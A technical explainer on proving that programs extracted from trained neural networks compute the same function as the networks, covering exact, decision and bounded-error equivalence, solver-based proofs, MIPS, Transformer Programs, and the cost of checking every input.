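# Proving that a program extracted from a neural network computes the same function as the network

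## The network, the extracted program and the claim that they agree

Program extraction means recovering readable code, or a finite-state machine (a device with finitely many internal states and fixed rules for moving between them), from a trained neural network. People who extract such a program normally claim that it computes what the network computes. The easy way to support this claim is to run both on a few thousand inputs and count how often their outputs match. A proof is harder because it has to cover every input that the claim covers, including those no one has tested.

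### A network is a function

Once training has ended, a neural network is a fixed function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes this function as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b and applies an activation function f, then passes the result, f(Ax + b), to the next layer. Training sets the numbers in A and b. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLU layers is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each region.

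A person can have all of a network's weights and still not know what function it computes. Bollig compares two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has only weights of 1, 0 or −1 and computes the maximum of its inputs exactly. The second has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and it returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). These outputs are close to the maximum, but if "the same function" means the same outputs, the program `return max(x1, x2)` would be wrong on all three inputs.

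An even smaller network is enough to show most of what a proof involves:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Its inputs are 0 or 1, which gives four cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | N(x₁, x₂) | x₁ xor x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. So the extracted program P is a single line, `return x1 xor x2`. (These weights are suspiciously clean. A real training run tends to end near whole numbers rather than on them.)

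### What a proof has to rule out

The general claim is that N(x) and P(x) agree for every x in the domain D. Here "agree" means that the outputs are identical, which is exact equivalence. Weaker relations, such as picking the same answer or staying within a small error, are also worth proving. The domain is the set of inputs the claim covers, and without it the claim has no definite meaning. For the exclusive-or network with D = {0, 1}², the table above is a complete proof. If the inputs can also take the value 2, the claim is false, because N(2, 0) = 2 − 2·1 = 0, while Python's bitwise exclusive-or of 2 and 0 is 2. An input in the domain for which the outputs differ is a counterexample, and a single counterexample disproves the claim. Proving equivalence means showing that none exists.

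With four inputs, one can check each of them. With more, people turn to a solver, which takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. SAT solvers work on true-or-false variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic, and mixed-integer solvers work on linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an SMT solver to search for an x in D on which the network's circuit (the subset of its components that carries out the behaviour) and the program differ. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that the two are equivalent over D, while "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample.

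The solver needs the network as a formula. Bollig replaces each y = ReLU(z) with the condition that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The exclusive-or network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations of cases to check.

- Both units are off. Then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so both inputs are 0, and N and P both return 0.
- Only the unit for x₁ + x₂ is on. The sum is then exactly 1, and both return 1.
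- Both are on. The sum exceeds 1, so both inputs are 1, N returns 2 − 2 = 0 and so does P.
- Only the unit for x₁ + x₂ − 1 is on. This would need a sum that is at most 0 and also greater than 1, which is impossible.

None of the four allows a difference, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". Bollig proves that questions of this kind are decidable for ReLU networks if the specification can be written in linear arithmetic over the real numbers. This means that some procedure always halts with the right answer, though it may take far too long. *BlockCert* (2025) names Reluplex, Marabou and α,β-CROWN as tools that combine SMT solving with the propagation of linear bounds, and describes their guarantees as available for moderately sized models.

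A solver's verdict can mislead in two ways. First, a solver uses exact real or rational numbers, whereas a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* states that its proofs concern the exact version, and adds separate checks on the code that actually runs. (For the exclusive-or network on 0 and 1, rounding makes no difference, since floating point handles small whole numbers exactly.) Second, a solver also returns "unsatisfiable" when the constraints contradict each other by accident. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) guards against this. It translates a tiny network with inputs −1 and +1 into a Petri net, a model made of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. After running all the inputs, it uses a checker to test whether any execution can pair an input with an output that breaks exclusive-or, and the checker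 finds that none can. The same test on the right outputs returns "satisfiable", so the first result was not caused by contradictory constraints.

### Equivalence, correctness and a clean test

Write T(x) for the answer that the task requires on input x. Three different claims about an extracted program then tend to run together:

- equivalence: N(x) = P(x) for every x in D;
- correctness: P(x) = T(x) for every x in D;
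- test agreement: N(x) = P(x) for every x in some finite sample from D.

A program is equivalent to a network if it computes the same function, even if the network performs its task badly, so a perfect extraction reproduces every mistake the network makes. Correctness is measured against the task instead, so a program can be correct and still compute a very different function from the network. An equivalent program agrees with the network on every test, but agreement on tests proves equivalence only if the tests cover the whole domain. For example, the program `return x1 or x2` agrees with the exclusive-or network on three of the four possible inputs, and it would pass any test that omitted (1, 1).

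If P equals N on D, then proving P correct on D also proves N correct on D, and any input in D where P is wrong is one where N is wrong too.

### Code from recurrent networks: MIPS

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, an automatic program extractor for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from step to step. At step i, it reads the element xᵢ, updates the hidden state to hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and outputs yᵢ = g(hᵢ). In MIPS, f and g are small networks.

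MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect accuracy on a test batch of 65,536 samples. It then simplifies the weights, mostly by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which in principle doesn't affect the network's behaviour. But the last simplification step rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. This changes the function slightly, so MIPS extracts the program from a network that is close to the trained one but not identical to it.

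The next stage extracts a finite-state machine. Michaud and colleagues plotted the hidden states that occur on the training data and found that they often form tight clusters or lie on a grid. An "integer autoencoder" finds the grid and replaces each hidden value with an integer. For example, the gaps between the hidden values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the autoencoder rewrites the values as 0.2 + 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} and keeps only the integers. This turns f and g into lookup tables over integers or bits. The last stage, symbolic regression, looks for the simplest formula that reproduces each table and inserts the formulas into a template loop. For the exclusive-or of two bit strings, the body of that loop is essentially `next_a = b ^ c`. The smallest network the search found for this task has a single number as its hidden state and two ReLU units on the way to the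 output, the same shape as the network N.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 Turbo to write code for the same benchmark. It solved 30 tasks, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. A task counted as solved if the Python program performed it with 100% accuracy, so the criterion compares the program with the task, not with the network. Since the network had also scored 100% on a test batch, the two agree wherever both match the task. This agreement is inferred from their separate scores and covers only part of the domain. For example, two bit strings of length ten can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different pairs, and a batch of 65,536 contains at most a sixteenth of them. Michaud and colleagues describe their aim as "equivalent input-output behavior", but they explain this as the requirement that a program should score 100% on a dataset if the network does.

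Michaud and colleagues also verified one of the programs, the one for binary addition. MIPS had rediscovered the ripple-carry adder, the schoolbook method with a carry bit. They rewrote the code in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and annotated it by hand. Dafny then verified that the program adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. This proves nothing about the recurrent network, because the proof would still hold if the network failed on some pair outside the test batch.

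MIPS failed on some tasks. One was to compute the difference between the absolute values of the current number and the previous one. Noise in the hidden states put the wrong integer into a few entries of the lookup table, and the search found no formula. On the majority tasks, the network stored continuous quantities, so there was no finite machine to find. MIPS assumes that the network's underlying computation is discrete, and one should expect small errors in the extracted program where that is only approximately true.

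### Code by construction: Transformer Programs

One approach is to design the network so that equivalence needs no separate proof. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does roughly this for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, digits, symbols) and uses components called attention heads to carry information from one position to another. In a Transformer Program, each internal quantity is a named variable with its own slot. A typical attention head reads one variable at the current position and one at the others, uses a table to check which values match, and copies a value from the closest matching position. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

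Each of these parts corresponds to a few lines of Python, so the conversion is mechanical. Friedman and colleagues call the resulting program functionally identical to the transformer. If each component computes the same function as its piece of code, then the whole transformer and the whole program agree on every input, so the claim doesn't depend on a test set.

The guarantee covers only equivalence, so the program and the network can make the same mistakes. On seven small algorithmic tasks, the best programs' accuracy ranged from 100% for the histogram task (label each position with the number of times its value occurs) to 75.69% for ranking values by frequency, with five of the seven above 99%. Three years later, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined the errors in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained 2,160 models across nine tasks, 48 configurations and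 five random seeds, and scored complete answers as well as single tokens. The selected program for addition got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of whole answers. For frequency ranking, the figures were 82.89% and 16.45%. These were the best models in the grid, and other seeds often did worse.

The histogram program had a perfect score on both measures, so Lee and colleagues used an existing verifier to search for an input with a wrong answer. The verifier translates the model's weights and the task's specification into constraints for Z3, an SMT solver. They accepted a counterexample only after running the extracted Python on it and seeing it fail. This replay catches false alarms, but when Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" there is no input to replay, and one has to trust the translation. Z3 found a counterexample, a legal input consisting of seven copies of the symbol 4. The right answer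 is seven at every position, and the program returned six.

In the code, the program counts the 4s correctly and gets seven, but it has to choose its answer from labels that run from one to six, because the labels came from the training data and no training example required a seven. The network has no output for seven either, so the program is presumably a faithful copy of it here, even though the answer is wrong. The sampled test showed neither the agreement nor the error.

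A missing label explained only some of the errors. Lee and colleagues ran another histogram model with the same configuration on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and it got 42 wrong. Six of these contained a value seven times, but in the other 36 the largest count was six, a label the model did have. A test on 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly from that domain would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with large counts, all five retrained models answered every sequence correctly.

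Reading the code does not always help as much as it did with the missing seven. Lee and colleagues' frequency-ranking program ran to 2,145 lines. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. They traced the error to a weight applied to a correct count, which lowered the score of the correct answer, 3, by 8.584 and that of 4 by only 1.445. They explain this one mistake convincingly but do not claim to have recovered the whole algorithm.

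"The network" can mean either the model used during training or the discrete model produced by extraction. Gradient descent cannot train hard yes-or-no choices directly, so during training a Transformer Program blends several options and gradually sharpens the blend. Extraction keeps only the top option in each blend. The Python program computes the same function as the resulting discrete network, but not necessarily the same function as the blended one, so the blended model's accuracy can't be taken as the program's. On addition, the blended model got 90.50% of answers right at one point in training, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16%, even though the program's scoring rule ignored filler positions and was, if anything, more lenient.

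Extraction from ordinary transformers, without such constraints, is more recent. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a trained transformer as a program in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. They then intervene on the components to find a small subprogram that suffices. They tested the method on small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, and it often recovered simple programs when the model also worked on longer inputs. The rewriting is meant to be faithful, but I expect exact equivalence to be most at risk when the program is cut down to a small subprogram.

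### What equivalence is for

People want readable code because they can prove things about it. If N equals P on D, any property proved for all outputs of P on D also holds for all outputs of N on D. For example, the program `return x1 xor x2` returns only 0 or 1 when its inputs are 0 or 1, so the exclusive-or network does too. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside D, where the network can return other values, such as N(3, 0) = 3 − 4 = −1.

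A proof about an extracted program applies to the network only if the two are shown to compute the same function. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies programs in C-RASP, a language of counting rules that earlier research ties closely to what transformers can learn. It translates these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems with strong automatic checkers. The checkers can then prove, for instance, that two programs accept exactly the same strings. Part of the appeal is that verifying transformers directly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. Verifying C-RASP programs is also undecidable in general, but the paper's tool needed at most 300 seconds for each benchmark, including the time to learn the program. The paper offers C-RASP as an interpretable surrogate, a simpler stand-in for a transformer.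 However, its learner searches for a program that fits a set of example strings and does not use a transformer's weights. A transformer trained on the same strings could differ from the program on any string outside the set, and a proof about the program would not reveal the difference.

Sometimes it is right to run the program and discard the network, and then it doesn't matter whether the two agree. The MIPS adder, for example, has been proved correct, so anyone who wants to add ten-bit numbers can use it without the recurrent network, which was only a way of finding the code. The same is true for any task that someone can specify exactly, once a program is proved to meet the specification. It is also true for a program that performs well enough in its own tests and is proved to have the one property its user cares about.

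But networks are useful mostly for tasks that no one can specify. Bollig remarks that if we could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, we probably would not need a neural network for it. The program may also perform worse than a network. Friedman and colleagues found that standard transformers beat Transformer Programs on most of their algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. And often the program will not replace the network however well it performs, because the network is already in use and an auditor wants to know how it behaves, or because the program describes one circuit inside a larger model that still has to run. In those cases, a proof about the program applies to the system in use only if someone has also proved that the program and the network agree.

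## Exact agreement, equal decisions and bounded error

A network and a program can agree in several senses. They differ in how hard they are to satisfy and in what they allow one to conclude about the network. For the clean exclusive-or network, which returned exactly 0 or 1 on every input, the choice hardly mattered. A trained network is usually less tidy. Suppose that training left the first-layer weights at 1.02 and 0.99 in both units:

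N′(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(1.02x₁ + 0.99x₂) − 2·ReLU(1.02x₁ + 0.99x₂ − 1)

The program P is still `return x1 xor x2`, and the domain D is still {0, 1}².

| x₁ | x₂ | N′(x₁, x₂) | P(x₁, x₂) | Difference | N′ after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

### Exact equivalence and equal decisions

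The strongest relation is exact equivalence, N(x) = P(x) for every x in D, where N can now be any network. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) defines this relation and several weaker ones for pairs of networks. The definitions also apply when one of the pair is a program. N′ and P differ on three of the table's four rows, so they are not exactly equivalent, although N′ has clearly learned exclusive-or.

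Many networks produce one score for each possible answer, and the user takes the answer with the highest score. Decision equivalence compares only these answers:

argmaxᵢ Nᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ Pᵢ(x) for every x in D.

Here Nᵢ(x) is the score for answer i, and argmax picks the i with the highest score. N′ has a single output y, so we use y as the score for answer 1 and 1 − y as the score for answer 0. Argmax then picks answer 1 exactly when y is above 0.5, which amounts to rounding y. We score P's output the same way. The last column of the table matches P on every row, so N′ and P are decision equivalent.

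The definition needs a rule for ties, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues choose the answer with the lower index. They also define a stricter relation that requires the first k places of the ranking to match. For example, the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) rank the three answers in the same order, so they match for every k.

Sometimes only a few of the answers matter. A language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, but someone who studies how it closes quotations may only want to know whether it prefers a single or a double quotation mark. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* therefore compares decisions over a set C of candidate answers:

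argmax over i in C of Nᵢ(x) = argmax over i in C of Pᵢ(x) for every x in D.

With the two quotation marks as C, this claim can be true even if the model gives its highest score to a comma.

### Bounded error

If the numbers themselves matter, one can put a limit on how far apart they are. ε-equivalence requires that

maxᵢ |Nᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D.

The maximum runs over the outputs, so ε limits the error in the worst coordinate. The smallest ε for which N′ and P are ε-equivalent is 0.02, because of the row (1, 0). Eleftheriadis and colleagues require an error strictly below ε, so under their definition ε would have to exceed 0.02. The definition used here allows an error of at most ε, so setting ε to 0 gives exact equivalence.

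One could also add up the errors of all outputs or take the Euclidean distance, which can give a different number. If N′ has the two scores y and 1 − y, both are off by 0.02 on the row (1, 0), so the largest error is 0.02 and the sum is 0.04. The largest error is convenient for a solver because linear constraints can express that at least one output differs by more than ε, whereas the Euclidean distance involves squares.

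In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) recommend ε-equivalence for networks that predict quantities and decision equivalence for classifiers. Many extracted programs return an answer without scores. Applying ε-equivalence to such a program requires inventing scores, for example 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others. A network's raw scores can be any size, so they may be far from these values even if the network always picks the same answer as the program.

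Weakening the claim from exact agreement to bounded error or equal decisions does not make the worst case easier. The same 2021 paper proves that deciding ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample to a false claim is quick to check, but every known method that can prove all true claims takes exponential time on some networks. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove that deciding decision equivalence is also coNP-complete.

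### Allowing exceptions

Each relation so far has to hold on every input in the domain. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define one that tolerates exceptions. Their attack reconstructs a network's weights by querying it on inputs of the attacker's choice, and they needed a measure of how good the copy was. Two functions are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if

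Pr[ |N(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where x is a random input from D. So a fraction δ of the inputs may have an error above ε, and that error may be arbitrarily large. If all four rows are equally likely, N′ and P are (0.02, 0)-functionally equivalent. They are also (0.01, ¼)-functionally equivalent, because only one row has an error above 0.01, and (0, ¾)-functionally equivalent, because one row has no error at all. For ε = 0, the smallest possible δ is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two differ.

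Allowing even a tiny δ can make ε much smaller. For a network with 1,110 parameters, Carlini and colleagues report an ε of 2^−31.7 at δ = 10⁻⁹, which they estimated by sampling, and a worst-case ε of 2^−23.4 at δ = 0. The worst-case ε is about 300 times as large, but it is an upper bound, so the true gap may be smaller.

Another option is to choose the exceptions by how sure the network is. Teuber and colleagues' 2024 paper deals with networks that someone has pruned, meaning that they removed some of the units. Pruning almost always changes a few decisions somewhere, so decision equivalence over a large domain is usually false. They therefore require equal decisions only where the original network is confident. Confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

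softmaxᵢ(z) = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

The claim is that N and P pick the same answer on every x in D for which some softmaxᵢ(N(x)) is at least c, where c is a threshold of at least ½. Teuber and colleagues' tool VeryDiff proves claims of this kind. They call the threshold δ, but it is unrelated to the δ of Carlini and colleagues.

With scores y and 1 − y, the confidence of N′ on the four rows is 0.731, 0.727, 0.723 and 0.735. At c = 0.73, the claim covers only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The right answer to both is 0, so the program `return 0` satisfies the claim. At c = 0.9, the claim covers no inputs, so every program satisfies it. A reader of such a proof therefore needs to know how much of the domain lies above the threshold. That depends partly on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the decisions of N′ unchanged but raises its confidence above 0.999 on every row.

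### The margin lemma

ε-equivalence concerns scores and decision equivalence concerns answers. The margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest, connects them.

**Lemma.** If every score of N is within ε of the corresponding score of P on an input x, and P's margin on x is greater than 2ε, then N and P pick the same answer on x.

*Proof.* Let k be the answer that P picks, and let j be any other answer. In the worst case, N's score for k is lower than P's by ε, and its score for j is higher by ε. So Nₖ(x) ≥ Pₖ(x) − ε and Nⱼ(x) ≤ Pⱼ(x) + ε. Subtracting gives

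Nₖ(x) − Nⱼ(x) ≥ Pₖ(x) − Pⱼ(x) − 2ε > 0.

So k has a higher score than every other answer in N as well. ∎

In the exclusive-or example, P's scores are always 1 and 0, so its margin is 1 on every row. Since 1 is greater than 2 × 0.02, N′ and P must make the same decisions. The same is true of any network whose output stays within 0.49 of P's.

The 2ε in the lemma can't be made smaller. If P's scores are 0.52 and 0.48 and ε is 0.02, the margin is exactly 2ε, and N's scores could both be 0.50. N's decision then depends on the rule for ties.

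The proof still works if N and P trade places, so one can use the network's margin instead of the program's. This links the lemma to confidence. Suppose that the network has confidence of at least c in answer i. Multiplying out the softmax formula gives (1 − c)·e^zᵢ ≥ c·Σ e^zⱼ, where the sum runs over the other answers. Every term in the sum is positive, so the inequality also holds for each e^zⱼ alone, and taking logarithms gives

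zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(c / (1 − c)).

High confidence therefore guarantees a large margin. If ε is 1, the lemma needs a margin above 2, which any confidence above about 0.881 guarantees. In general, ε-equivalence implies equal decisions wherever the network's confidence is above 1/(1 + e^(−2ε)).

Teuber and colleagues replace the softmax condition with the margin condition because the margin condition is linear. With two answers, the conditions are equivalent. With more answers, the margin condition also admits some inputs on which the network's confidence is below c. For example, if one of ten answers has a softmax value nine times that of each of the others, it has the margin that corresponds to c = 0.9, but its confidence is 0.5. A proof that covers these extra inputs is still valid, but an attempted proof may fail on an input outside the original claim.

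### Which relation implies which

Exact equivalence implies all the others, provided the decisions come from the same scores. ε-equivalence implies (ε, δ)-functional equivalence for every δ, and decision equivalence implies equal decisions above any confidence threshold. Most of the other implications fail.

| Relation | Does not imply | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence with ε = 0.02 | exact equivalence | N′ and P |
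| ε-equivalence with ε = 0.02 | decision equivalence | scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) |
| decision equivalence | ε-equivalence | scores (1000, 0) and (1, 0), which differ by 999 |
| (0, ¼)-functional equivalence | decision equivalence, or ε-equivalence for any ε below 1 | the clean network N and `return x1 or x2`, which differ by 1 on (1, 1) |
| equal decisions at confidence 0.73 | decision equivalence | N′ and `return 0` |
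| decision equivalence over candidates a and b | decision equivalence over a, b and c | scores (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3) |
| decision equivalence over a, b and c | decision equivalence over candidates b and c | scores (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) |

The last counterexample works because a wins in both cases, so decision equivalence over all three answers doesn't constrain how b and c compare. If the winner is always one of the candidates, decision equivalence over all answers does imply decision equivalence over the candidates. If the whole ranking matches, decisions match over every set of candidates.

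Setting δ to 0 rules out every exception on a finite domain if every input has a positive probability. On a continuous domain, exceptions can remain. For example, a program might contain the line `if x1 == 0.5: return 7`. A random real number between 0 and 1 equals 0.5 with probability zero, so the program could be (ε, 0)-functionally equivalent to a network and still be badly wrong when `x1` is 0.5.

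ε-equivalence and equal decisions also differ in practice. Teuber and colleagues checked both relations on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with ε = 1, and on some test problems only one of the two relations held.

### Chains of proofs

A proof often relates the network to the program through an intermediate object. For example, one can round the first-layer weights of N′ to whole numbers to get the clean network N, then compare N′ with N and N with P. MIPS, the program extractor for recurrent networks, includes a rounding step of this kind.

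Errors add along such a chain. If N is within ε₁ of Q and Q is within ε₂ of P, then on every input

|N(x) − P(x)| ≤ |N(x) − Q(x)| + |Q(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

For N′ the total is 0.02 + 0, because N and P are exactly equivalent on D. In other cases the bound may be larger than the actual error, since errors in opposite directions cancel. With (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, the exceptions add up as well as the errors, because the two links could fail on different inputs. The result is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-functional equivalence.

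A chain of comparisons of any length preserves exact equivalence and decision equivalence. If N and Q always give the same answer, and so do Q and P, then N and P do as well. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses this for circuits that are hard to encode for a solver, comparing the circuit with a surrogate and the surrogate with a program. Both comparisons have to cover the same domain, or the conclusion holds only on the inputs they share.

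*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) also relies on the transitivity of exact equivalence. Its tool, Emerge, represents two implementations of a model as graphs of operations and groups equivalent nodes into classes, using rewrite rules that work in both directions. It can put two nodes in the same class after any number of rewrites because each rewrite preserves exact equivalence. Classes of "nearly equal" nodes would not work, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

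Simplifying a network before extracting a program can also introduce error, which counts toward the total that the final claim allows. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) describes an exact method of shrinking a network, which preserves its function, and an approximate method, which may change the function but comes with a bound on the deviation.

When a chain mixes relations, only some of the guarantees carry over. If N is within ε of Q, and Q is decision equivalent to P, then N and P make the same decision wherever Q's margin is above 2ε. Their scores may differ widely, because decision equivalence doesn't require P's scores to be close to Q's. Equal decisions under a confidence threshold don't chain without further conditions. Take a threshold of c = 0.9 and an input on which N has scores (5, 0), Q has (0.1, 0) and P has (0, 1). N's confidence is above the threshold, and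 Q gives the same answer as N. But Q's confidence is below the threshold, so the claim about Q and P doesn't cover this input, and P can give a different answer from N, as it does here.

### Which properties carry over

How much a proof about the program shows about the network depends on the relation between the two and on the property proved. The table covers three properties of P: its outputs never exceed b, it never gives the forbidden answer k, and it gives the same answer on two nearby inputs x and x′, both of which must be in D.

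| Relation | Outputs at most b | Never answers k | Same answer on x and x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact equivalence | carries over | carries over | carries over |
| decision equivalence | no conclusion | carries over | carries over |
| ε-equivalence | N's outputs are at most b + ε | carries over if P always scores some other answer more than 2ε above k | carries over if P's margin is above 2ε on both |
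| (ε, δ)-functional equivalence | at most b + ε, except on a fraction δ of inputs | as for ε-equivalence, except on a fraction δ | no conclusion for a particular pair |
| equal decisions at confidence c | no conclusion | N never answers k with confidence c or more | carries over if N's confidence is at least c on both |

P returns values between 0 and 1, so N′ must return values between −0.02 and 1.02. P also returns only whole numbers, but this implies only that the outputs of N′ are within 0.02 of whole numbers, not that they are whole numbers.

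To prove that the network stays below b, one has to prove that the program stays below b − ε. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, did the equivalent for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They compressed each of 27 ACAS Xu networks from six hidden layers of 50 units to two layers of 10. Then they computed a bound ε on the difference between each network and its compressed version, enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ε and checked the compressed network against the enlarged set.

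This proved 18 of the 27 original networks safe. For one of them, the check took 0.2 seconds on the small network and 94 seconds on the original, although the shorter time apparently excludes the time spent computing ε. The other nine cases remained undecided. Checking those original networks directly showed that three were unsafe and six were safe. The method failed on the six safe networks because the small network was too poor a copy, with ε between 0.037 and 0.184, compared with at most 0.026 in all 18 successful cases.

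An undecided case can sometimes be resolved using an input on which the program exceeds b. If the program exceeds b by more than ε, the network exceeds b on that input too. If it exceeds b by less, running the network on that input shows whether the network also exceeds b.

**Forbidden answers.** Decision equivalence is ideal for proving that a model never gives a forbidden answer, because this property concerns only the model's answers. Even equivalence over a few candidates can be enough. Suppose a program chooses between a single and a double quotation mark, and never picks the single one after a double one has opened the quotation. If the model always makes the same choice between these two candidates, it scores the double mark above the single one in those cases. The single mark therefore can't have the highest score in the whole vocabulary, though some other token may score higher than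 both. If the forbidden answer isn't among the candidates, equivalence over them doesn't prove that the model never gives it.

(ε, δ)-functional equivalence still allows the forbidden answer on a fraction δ of inputs. This could be acceptable if inputs arrive at random from the stated distribution, but it is much less reassuring if someone can search for the exceptions and submit them on purpose.

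**Stability.** If P's output changes by at most s between x and x′, then under ε-equivalence N's output changes by at most s + 2ε, because it can differ from P's by up to ε at each input. Exclusive-or changes by 1 whenever one input flips, so the output of N′ must change by between 0.96 and 1.04. The actual change is between 0.98 and 1.

The term 2ε doesn't shrink as x and x′ move closer together. A smooth program can be within ε of a network whose output has small but very steep ripples, so a proof that the program changes slowly doesn't show that the network does. (ε, δ)-functional equivalence guarantees even less, because the exceptions may be few but scattered so finely that every input has one nearby.

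The domain matters most for stability. A proof of equivalence on {0, 1}² doesn't cover (1.01, 0), so carrying over stability under small input changes requires a proof on a domain that includes the changed inputs.

Some kinds of stability can't carry over under any of these relations because they concern the network's internals. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* examines whether a circuit keeps its answer when each number in its last internal vector r shifts by up to η. In its simplest setting, the score for answer t is uₜ·r + bₜ, where uₜ is a fixed list of weights and bₜ is a constant. The shift can reduce the lead of the winning answer y over t by at most η times the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of u_y and uₜ. The answer is stable exactly when each lead is larger than this bound. If the scores shift instead of r, the sum is 2, which gives the condition in the margin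 lemma. An extracted program has no vector r to shift, so this property has to be proved directly on the circuit.

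## Finite domains: checking every input and what it costs

When the domain is finite, one can prove that the network and the program compute the same function by running both on every input and checking that the outputs match. This needs no solver and hardly any mathematics. The four-row tables for N and N′ were proofs of this kind. Lee and colleagues similarly ran a histogram model on all 335,922 sequences of up to seven symbols, but they compared its outputs with the right answers instead of with a second function.

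### Running both on every input

For a network with one output, the whole method fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
worst, counterexamples = 0, []
for x in D:
    n, p = N(x), P(x)
    worst = max(worst, abs(n - p))
    if round(n) != round(p):
        counterexamples.append(x)
```

For N′ and P on {0, 1}², the loop ends with `worst` at 0.02 and an empty list, so one run shows that the two are both 0.02-equivalent and decision equivalent. If the list isn't empty, its length divided by the size of the domain is the exact disagreement rate for equally likely inputs, which a random test could only estimate.

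The result covers the two functions that actually ran, and the same network can compute different functions in different setups. Computers round when they add floating-point numbers, so the order of the additions can change the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Computing a network's output involves many such sums, and their order depends on the software version and the processor. It often also depends on the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), because software libraries use different routines for different sizes. Switching to a shorter number format changes the outputs further.

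An exhaustive run proves agreement for one set of weights, one version of the code, one kind of hardware, one number format and one batch size. The proof covers the deployed network only if all of these match the deployment. The network must also be deterministic. Some parallel routines add numbers in whatever order the parts finish, which can change the output, so one run per input doesn't prove what the next run will output. The program must also be deterministic, and it must halt on every input in the domain.

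A proof by checking every input applies directly to the system that runs, including its rounding. A solver's proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so it leaves open whether rounding changes the result.

For decisions, the margin lemma gives some slack. Suppose that the smallest margin in the whole run was 0.01, and that moving to another chip changes no score by more than 0.001. Since 0.01 is greater than 2 × 0.001, every decision stays the same on the new chip. (The bound of 0.001 has to hold on every input, so a few spot checks don't establish it.)

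### The cost

The table assumes that a machine can run and compare both functions a million times a second.

| Domain | Inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| sequences of one to seven values from six symbols | 335,922 | 0.3 seconds |
| pairs of ten-bit numbers | 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million | 1 second |
| one single-precision number (32 bits) | 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| three-token prompts for GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens | 50,257³ ≈ 1.27 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
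| strings of length ten over 32 tokens | 32¹⁰ ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
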